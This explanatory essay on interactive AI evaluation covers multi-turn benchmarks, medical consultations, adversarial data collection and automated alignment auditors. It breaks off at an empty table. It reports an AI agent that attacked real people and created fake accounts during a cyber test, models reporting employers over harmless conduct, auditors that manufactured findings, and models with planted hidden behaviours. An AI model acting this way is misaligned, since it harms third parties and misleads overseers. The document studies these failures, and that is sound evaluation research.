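For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid online workers to answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. The study collected 7,336 conversations.

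The researchers also tested each model alone, 50 times per question. When a model could answer only with the letter of an option, as many leaderboards require, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. When it could answer in free text, the average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the discrepancy therefore came from the restrictive answer format, which a static test can avoid by accepting free-text answers.

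The remaining differences went in both directions. With GPT-4o, people were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. When people used the models, that lead shrank to 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they tried each question themselves first.

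One reason is that people often left out information. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the person copies the question almost word for word, the model answers and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o always answered the question correctly on its own. In 64% of them, GPT-4o gave the person a wrong answer or no clear answer. The person had often asked a related but different question, for example by omitting a number needed for the calculation.

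People also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which were more common. This helped the weaker model and narrowed the gap. The result depends on the people as well as the model, so more careful users could raise the score without any change to the software. A company might still reasonably conclude that the small model is good enough for its staff.

### One instruction in several pieces

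Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used a simulated user so that they could control what each message revealed. They took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. In one GSM8K problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to collect 60. In outline, the five shards are:

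1. How long will Jay take to get ready for a snowball fight?
2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth shard will get three hours, and it has to abandon that answer when a later shard introduces the melting.

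GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. A model that asked how many snowballs Jay wanted would probably get that number next. The researchers compared these conversations with two single-message versions, one with the original instruction and one with all the shards in a bulleted list. The list was a control for the rewording. If splitting the instructions had lost information, scores on the list version would have dropped too, but they averaged 95% of the scores on the original instructions.

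When the shards arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original instructions. The 15 models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and even the strongest, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost more than a third of their scores. The paper describes the overall result as a fall from 90% to 65%, but its table of results implies a larger fall, from about 84% to 49% on average across the models, on the four tasks marked right or wrong (code, database queries, commands to software tools and arithmetic).

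Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times to separate lost aptitude from lost reliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. GPT-4.1's 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71, but its 10th percentile fell from 68 to 24. They conclude that the models mostly keep their abilities in conversation but use them much less consistently.

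The division between ability and reliability is less clear for right-or-wrong tasks. Under the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that solves a problem in two of ten runs has a 90th-percentile score of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability, although many people would call it a loss of ability.

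In the transcripts, models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers, which may explain why the scores fell. When the simulated user repeated all the shards at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score on the four right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the same list at the start. The model had all the information in both cases, so the earlier exchanges probably account for much of the remaining gap.

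### Results for newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 (2025) onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of the same tasks. The eight models they tested averaged 91.7% when they received the complete instruction at once and 55.4% when they received it one shard at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models from 2026 solved when the instruction came in one message and when it came over several turns.

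| Model | Code | Arithmetic | Database queries | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

Models have become much more robust on programming tasks, perhaps because developers now train them for long coding sessions. Contamination may also have helped, because some of the problems come from HumanEval, which at least one recent model can reproduce almost in full. A model that has memorised a problem may recognise it from the first shard. The improvement is fragile, though. When the simulated user added two clarifications that changed nothing about the task, Claude Sonnet 5's score on code fell from 88% to 58% and Gemini's from 99% to 68%.

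Five of the six strongest models, from four developers, had database scores of 42% or 43%, which suggests that something in the test may be limiting them all. One possible cause is the marking. Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, so a model that had already written the right query might lose the mark by not repeating it there. Laban and colleagues instead gave credit for the best answer at any point.

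Developers can train models to handle this kind of conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's own behaviour on complete instructions to teach it to answer when the instructions arrive in pieces. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on such tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model could evidently do many of the tasks already but lacked a way of handling the conversation.

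### Taking a patient's history

Patients often give doctors information in pieces because they don't know which details matter. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) converted 1,387 diagnostic cases from medical examinations and a journal's case reports into records with 24 fields each, such as symptoms and family history. Models first diagnosed each case from the complete record. They then received only a short note and had up to 20 turns to question a language model that played the patient and answered from the record.

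All 15 models scored lower in the consultations, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o, from 2024, fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. Four models from 2026 lost between 24 and 34 points, and the best of them, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72.0% to 41.9%. The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they uncovered only 10% to 37% of the information in the records. In 30% of a sample of 943 wrong diagnoses, the model failed to ask about something reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged instead of committing to a diagnosis, even when it had enough information.

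The models' ranking also changed. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from ninth on the complete records to second in the consultations, while DeepSeek-Chat fell from third to seventh. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.75. A hospital choosing a model to interview patients could therefore pick the wrong one if it relied on the static scores.

Mohamed and colleagues also varied how the patient spoke but kept the medical facts the same. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated, and broken English also lowered it. A score based on a tidy record doesn't measure these effects. When one simulated patient with heart failure talked vaguely about eating too much salt, the model attributed the problem to the stomach. When a better-informed patient with the same condition mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling,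 the model asked the right follow-up questions.

The gap was even larger in a randomised trial with 1,298 human participants, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in 2026 and cited by Mohamed and colleagues. Language models working alone identified the medical conditions in 94.9% of the scenarios, but participants using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%.

### When no information is missing

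In the sharded tasks and the consultations, the model must handle both incomplete information and conversation. Other experiments separate the two.

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, either alone or as the last message of a conversation. The earlier messages were on related topics, but the final prompt always made sense without them. Another model had written the earlier replies, so every system saw the same history. The dialogue was therefore scripted rather than interactive, but the test shows whether simply having a conversation beforehand affects the next answer.

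A judge model compared each system's answer in the conversation with the same system's answer to the prompt alone. The conversation answers won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B, where 50% would mean the judge had no preference. When the judge instead compared the answers with those of a fixed reference model, most systems scored within 2.5 points of their single-prompt results. These losses are small compared with those on the sharded tasks, so the main difficulty in the sharded tasks seems to be combining scattered information, including information that contradicts an earlier guess.

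Conversation can even raise scores. *ChainWorld* (2026) tested agents on chains of tasks on a computer desktop. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5, all from 2026, completed more chains when they received the tasks one at a time than when they received the whole list at once. Each message contained a complete task, so the agents had no reason to guess what was coming. The one-at-a-time version also divided the time between tasks differently, which may explain part of the gain.

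A conversation can also contain misleading suggestions. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested whether models keep a right answer. They took multiple-choice medical questions and first asked a model to choose between the right answer and one wrong option. In each later turn, they introduced another wrong option and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The model scored only if it kept the right answer to the end.

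On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the average score across 17 models fell from 57.4% to 41.0% when the models faced the alternative answers in turn instead of all at once. A model with consistent answers should score the same either way, since an option that beats all the others at once should also beat each of them in turn. GPT-4o lost between 5.5 and 16.8 points on the three question sets, while GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5. Some of the fall may be due to ordinary mistakes rather than persuasion, because the model has to be right several times in a row. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right at each of three turns would keep the right answer only 86% of the time.

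In a second test, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so the model should have kept answering "none of the above". GPT-5.2 kept that answer to the end on 70% of the MedQA questions and on 49% in each of the other two sets. The paper presents these results as falls of 21 to 35 points from single-message baselines. But those baselines are identical to the ones in the first test for every model and question set, so the paper appears to compare rejecting wrong answers with picking right ones. The size of the fall is therefore unreliable, although the final rates still show that GPT-5.2 often abandoned "none of the above".

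A third test makes a sounder comparison. After a model had rejected one wrong option, the researchers offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 switched 93% of the time when offered the right answer and 4% of the time when offered a wrong one. Qwen 3 32B, from 2025, switched just under half the time in both cases, so how often it switched did not depend on whether the suggestion was correct.

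Some of these weaknesses also appear in a single fixed message. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user proposed a change to the task and then withdrew it, leaving the right answer the same. Average scores fell by 8.1 points when this happened over a conversation, and by 7.5 points when one message contained the complete task, the proposal and the withdrawal. A fixed dataset could therefore test for this confusion almost as well.

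### A changed construct or a corrected measurement?

A lower score on an interactive version can mean two things. The static score may have overstated the ability being tested, in which case the new score corrects it. Or the interactive version may require an additional ability, in which case the two scores measure different constructs and both can be accurate.

To distinguish these cases, a researcher can remove the added demand and see whether the score recovers. Laban and colleagues did this by giving models all the shards at once. Scores returned to 95% of their original level, so the models could solve the problems when they had the information. The sharded conversations also tested whether they could keep track of a changing problem and give up a premature answer. Similarly, diagnosis from a complete record requires medical knowledge, while a consultation also requires the model to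 find out what is wrong with the patient and decide when it knows enough.

Models differ in these additional skills. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests models on arithmetic problems with missing facts, which they either request in a single turn or gather through a conversation. GPT-5-mini, from 2025, did about equally well both ways, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking was less accurate in conversation on the harder problems. The arithmetic was the same, so the difference seems to come from how well each model gathers information.

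The clearest corrections in these studies came from changing the static tests. Allowing free-text answers in ChatBench brought the models' scores closer to those of people using them. In MedRoundsQA, removing the multiple-choice options lowered scores by 10 to 26 points before any conversation, which suggests that many right answers had depended on seeing the options. A reader who compared multiple-choice scores with consultation scores would wrongly attribute that loss to interaction.

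A lower score in conversation therefore limits what people can infer from a static score, but doesn't refute it. Kimi-K2.5's 72% is evidence that it can diagnose cases like these from complete records, and a hospital might rely on it for a tool that reads such records. The 72% isn't evidence that the model can interview patients, and its 42% in conversation suggests that it can't yet interview them well.

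One objection is that simulated users withhold information artificially. Most people with Jay's problem would just type it all in. The 2026 version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* concedes that such small shards are unrealistic and describes the experiment as a "controlled underspecification stress test", not a measurement of ordinary conversation. To test the effect of splitting, Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into anything from two to eight shards. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 to 38 with two shards and to 19 with eight. All 31 instructions were unusually complex, though, so scores on simpler requests might fall less.

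In other ways the simulation made the task easier for the model. The simulated user always supplied every detail eventually and never changed its request, and the model could make several attempts. In ChatBench, real people had the full question in front of them and still left out important details.

In the medical consultations, three resident physicians also questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They averaged 48% correct, compared with 27% for five language models, and used fewer turns. The patient's answers therefore contained enough information for better diagnoses than the models made. But the physicians did not also diagnose the cases from complete records, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lost by having to ask for information.

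The objection is a good reason not to treat a 39% loss as an estimate for everyday use. But it doesn't explain away the loss, which also appears with real users and with patients whom doctors can diagnose more successfully. The size of the loss in practice depends on how closely simulated users resemble real ones, which is a separate question.

An interactive test's results for one kind of use may not hold for another. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 tasks, 50 of them from single-turn benchmarks, with a simulated programmer who revealed information over up to eight turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks within one turn (31.9%), GPT-6-Astra solved the most by the eighth (81.9%), and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. One task is worth 1.4 percentage points, so narrow leads could be due to chance. Still, a company whose programmers give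 up after two messages may need a different agent from one whose programmers keep going.

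## What do searching examiners find, and what does it mean if they find nothing?

A fixed list of questions reveals a weakness only if one of the questions happens to test for it. An examiner can instead search for weaknesses by trying one question after another until the system makes a mistake. Around 2019, language researchers began building datasets this way, paying crowdworkers (people who do small jobs online) to write questions that a particular model would get wrong.

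*Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes an influential example. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Each round of data collection had four steps:

1. A worker received a passage and one of the three labels, such as "contradicts".
2. The worker wrote a statement that deserved the label, hoping that the model would choose a different one.
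3. If the model chose correctly, the worker tried again. If it didn't, other people checked that the worker's label was right.
4. At the end of the round, the researchers trained a stronger model partly on the new data, and it became the next opponent.

People first tried to fool BERT-Large, and in later rounds they tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data chose the right label for about 91% of the items in an older inference dataset, but for only 44% of the test items from the third round. Guessing would score about 33%. In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers opened Dynabench, a website where anyone could try to fool the current model at inference, question answering, or recognising sentiment or hate speech.

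The workers adapted their questions to the model they were questioning, but the researchers published a passive dataset. Any later model has to answer questions adapted to a different system.

### Whose weaknesses do the questions measure?

Bowman and Dahl objected in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that keeping only the questions one model fails removes the parts of the task that the model already handles well. Suppose that model handles negation well but fails on dates. The dataset will be full of dates and have almost nothing on negation, so a new model that is good with dates but bad with negation will look better than it is. Low scores show that the questions are hard for current models, but not that they represent the task.

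Some evidence supports the objection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports an experiment in which 18 models took turns as the opponent, and a program filtered out the questions that were easy for that opponent. The ranking of the models on the remaining questions depended heavily on which model had been the opponent. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. The results for questions written by people were less clear, because only two of the models in the study had served as opponents for those questions.

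But models also share weaknesses. In *Beat the AI* (2020), workers wrote reading-comprehension questions to fool three models, of which RoBERTa was the strongest. After RoBERTa trained on the questions written to fool the weakest model, it scored 39.9 on questions it had previously failed, as measured by overlap with the right answer. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself gave a score of 41.0, only slightly higher.

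Training experiments also indicate how well such questions cover a task. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones. Longer searches may cover more of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages and updated the model to beat after each round. Models trained on the resulting data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary data.

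But more rounds are not guaranteed to help. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised process in which annotators find the current model's mistakes and a developer then fits a new model to all the data so far. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, because a model that fixes the latest mistakes may still make others. Disagreement about the right answers makes the problem worse. Combining several such sequences of rounds guarantees more progress, but the paper calls the benefit "more subtle than hoped", and the process becomes much more complicated. The theorem shows only that progress can stall, so it is compatible with the gains from 20 rounds.

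### Automated interviewers

Language models can now ask the questions, which makes it practical to examine every new system afresh. In *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the examiner model starts with a question from an ordinary benchmark, reads the answer and asks follow-up questions that require the same knowledge. Another model grades the conversation. Models that had trained on the benchmark's test items scored higher on the benchmark but no better, and sometimes worse, in conversation. The follow-ups therefore revealed memorisation that the benchmark score had hidden, although new questions written in advance on the same topics might have done so too.

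The examiner in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* also gives feedback. The paper tested six models on mathematics and on questions that call for explanations, and recorded how good the first answer was and how well the model used the feedback. A static score measures only the quality of the first answer.

In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues gave the examiner much more information. They used DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks with 365 separate requirements. One task is to build a program that recognises the sentiment of tweets. The program has to load a dataset, clean it, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save the accuracy to a file. A requirement counts only if the program also meets the requirements it depends on, so a model that fails to load the data gets no credit for the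 later steps.

The examiner sees the requirements, a reference solution, the model's program and any error messages from running it. It writes hints about the failed requirements, and the model submits a new version. Once a hint gets the model past the loading step, the examiner can see whether the model can do the rest. The table shows the average percentage of requirements that each model met on its own and after hints from GPT-4.1-mini.

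| Model | Alone | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

When the models worked alone, o4-mini ranked third, but it had the highest final score. GPT-4.1-mini got worse with hints, and GPT-3.5 often failed to produce a complete program when it had to revise one. Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests severely underestimate what models can do, but only two of these five models gained more than a point.

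The gains are also hard to interpret because some hints contained the answer. One hint specified the dataset to load and the configuration to use, "as shown in the reference solution". Every model improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment, where such information helps most. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave the hints, most models gained very little. A score with hints therefore depends on the examiner as well as the model.

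### Knowing a definition without being able to use it

Examiners often ask a person to define a concept and move on if the definition is good. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* when this is reasonable and why it may not be for a language model.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it might answer every question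 in the keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

The main experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They got about 27% of the questions on recognising examples wrong. The paper doubles this rate so that guessing would score 1, and reports it as 0.55.

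One objection is that giving a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even for people. A student who can recite the quadratic formula may not be able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required the model to classify several examples correctly, and report that this made later success only modestly more likely. But they counted success as getting ten further questions right. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so the standard partly measures consistency.

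Another objection is that people who know the definitions might fail the tasks too. In response, the paper gives examples of mistakes that people would not make, but it reports no measured failure rate for people. The missing rate matters most for psychology, where the models had to judge whether real internet forum posts showed a particular bias. Experts supplied the right answers, but a layperson who could define the bias might well disagree with some of them.

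In a further experiment, models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, answered the new questions and then graded their own answers. The failure rate was 0.62, which is again a doubled figure, so the grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because a model may also pass its own wrong answers. It is a lower bound only if every inconsistency is a misunderstanding rather than an ordinary slip.

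The experiments show that a correct definition was weak evidence of these models' ability to use a concept. Finding this out did not require an adaptive examiner. The main experiment asked models to both define and apply each concept from a list, and a passive dataset can include such pairs of questions.

### Auditing agents

Developers also use automated examiners to search for unwanted behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) described static tests for known risks and adversarial auditing to put a model under stress. Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

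Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, runs audits of this kind. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An auditor language model turns the seed into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, as a tester could with several copies of a machine. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

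Anthropic's first study with Petri tested 14 models with 111 seeds and found cases of deception. It also found models trying to report their employers for wrongdoing, sometimes over conduct as harmless as putting sugar in sweets. A model that reports harmless conduct may be responding to the suspicious tone of the story rather than to the conduct itself.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes two problems with current auditors. The scenarios they construct are often unrealistic. They also often miss hidden behaviours. In a test called AuditBench, researchers gave models hidden behaviours and made them hard to expose, and auditing systems that developers use mostly failed to find them.

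Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor by rewarding it for its results. When they rewarded alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them. When they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted, it learned to announce conclusions it had not established. They had more success with a judge that compared two investigations of the same model. Half of the training cases, including models with nothing planted in them, taught the auditor not to raise false alarms.

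After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus 4.6's. The failed attempts are a good reason to have someone check an auditor's findings, as the crowdworkers' colleagues did for *Adversarial NLI*.

### Success and failure are not symmetrical

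One verified success shows that a system has an ability, unless luck, memorised answers or outside help explains it. For example, if someone checks a circuit that a system designed and finds that it works, the system can design at least one circuit. Similarly, one verified failure refutes a universal claim, such as "this assistant never reveals a customer's password".

Whether or not an examiner finds a failure, the search doesn't show how often the system fails. If an examiner gets one assistant to leak a password after ten attempts and another after 10,000, the claim that the assistant never leaks passwords is false of both, but a bank would have good reason to prefer the second.

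A search that finds nothing supports a weaker conclusion, because it is evidence only against the faults it could have found. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The automated search for relevant transcripts had missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found no further incidents of similar severity. The larger search is much better evidence, but it still depends on the first scan recognising signs of internet access and on Claude recognising a break-in.

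The asymmetry matters especially for dangerous abilities, because people are reassured when the model fails. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack during a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have asked in the right way. Elicitation is the effort to get a system to perform as well as it can. Testers can improve the instructions, provide tools, allow more time, train the model briefly on similar tasks or let it try again. A model with an independent 20% chance of success at each attempt will probably fail a single test, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

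A failed search is more informative when the elicitation is better, but it is never conclusive, because someone may later find a better method or the system may have performed below its ability in the test. The evaluator can still support a narrower claim, such as that a skilled team with these tools and a month of work did not get the model to carry out the attack. That may be enough if likely attackers have fewer resources than the team.

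### How much does a clean record show?

When trials are independent and random, statistics gives a definite answer. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a customer-service assistant handles 3,000 test conversations without revealing a password, the upper bound on its leak rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That rate would still mean 1,000 leaks in a million conversations. Testers would need about three million conversations without a leak to lower the bound to one in a million.

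The rule gives a much tighter bound than the general margin of error for a score. For 3,000 trials, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality would give an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate, compared with the rule's 0.1%. But the rule is valid only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 conversations are 100 slight variations on each of 30 stories, and the assistant handles all variations of a story alike, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound is almost 10%. The bound also applies to real customers only if their conversations resemble the test conversations. If the testers were all polite and some customers try to trick the assistant, the real rate could be far higher than 0.1%.

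An adaptive search has no such simple bound. Suppose an examiner asks 3,000 questions, choosing each one to exploit the last answer, and finds nothing. This might be stronger evidence than 3,000 ordinary conversations if the examiner concentrated on likely weak points, or weaker if the examiner used 2,900 of the questions on one unpromising idea. Because the questions are not a random sample, we can conclude little from their number alone.

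Evaluators can apply the rule of three to whole audits instead. If an automated auditor runs 300 audits, starting afresh each time with independently drawn scenarios, and never finds a failure, the upper bound on its chance of finding one in another such audit is 1%. This bound applies only to that auditor, and a more effective one might find a failure every time.

It is therefore useful to estimate how often the auditor finds faults that are there, which reviewers can do by planting some. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor catches 70% of such faults and finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), which is about 7%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls only to about 18%. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted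 ones, which is difficult to check because nobody knows how many real faults went undetected.

### What a model says and what it does

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a dangerous behaviour that nobody had been looking for. It was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

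Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted. If nine in 43 was the model's true rate, an evaluator who ran the test only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

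In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The pattern was strongest in Mythos 5, but other companies' models showed it too.

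In these situations, Mythos 5 would have scored well on a list of questions about which attacks harm real people. Its correct answers might have been evidence that it could recognise harm, but they would not have been evidence that it would avoid causing it. This resembles the difference between defining a concept and using it, although here the model may have known what was harmful and failed to act on that knowledge.

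The original discovery came from an interactive task in which actions had real consequences, and from security staff who were watching the network, rather than from a searching examiner. The researchers searched deliberately afterwards, running simulated versions of the test to find out why the model had behaved that way. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to have believed it was in a simulation. Every kind of evaluation has to deal with how far systems recognise tests and how that affects the results.

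### METR's review of a search that found little

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The second claim rests partly on Anthropic's own alignment assessment, which found no such misalignment. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. Models might, for example, have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes.

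Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

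If Anthropic's methods would have produced similar reassuring results in a more dangerous situation, those results are little evidence of which situation the company is in. The argument that relies on the models' limited abilities is more secure for now, but it weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they examined the company's evidence without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the report and was written with access to much more private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's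 early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for outsiders to verify such claims. It has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. On this view, a reviewer can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would, but not yet whether passing them means the model is safe.

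### What European rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) already calls for more than fixed question sets. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, which could pose "systemic risks" under the Act, signatories agree to evaluate what the model can do and what it tends to do. They may use question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, but they must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities.

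Under the code, elicitation should be thorough enough to avoid underestimating the model, and should at least match the methods that people misusing it could realistically apply. Evaluators need suitable access, which may include versions of the model without its usual safeguards, and enough time, with 20 working days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must normally also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find any such evaluators.

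These terms make it harder for a developer to present a quick, half-hearted search as evidence of safety. But they regulate search effort and don't require evaluators to be able to find a minimum share of known faults. Two developers could each search for 20 days and find nothing, one using an auditor that catches most planted faults and the other using one that catches hardly any.

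## Can an interactive evaluator be gamed or fooled?

Developers can learn an interactive evaluator's tendencies even if they cannot learn its questions in advance. People who vote for the better of two answers may prefer the longer one, and a program that checks an agent's work may accept results its designers did not intend it to. These tendencies change little from one conversation to the next, so developers can optimise for them even if every question is new. Shieber's storage argument puts a limit on how much conversation a machine could memorise, but not on how well it could learn to suit its judges.

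### Judges who look for the human

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, in two windows. Both tried to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

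Some of the language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitator.

| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
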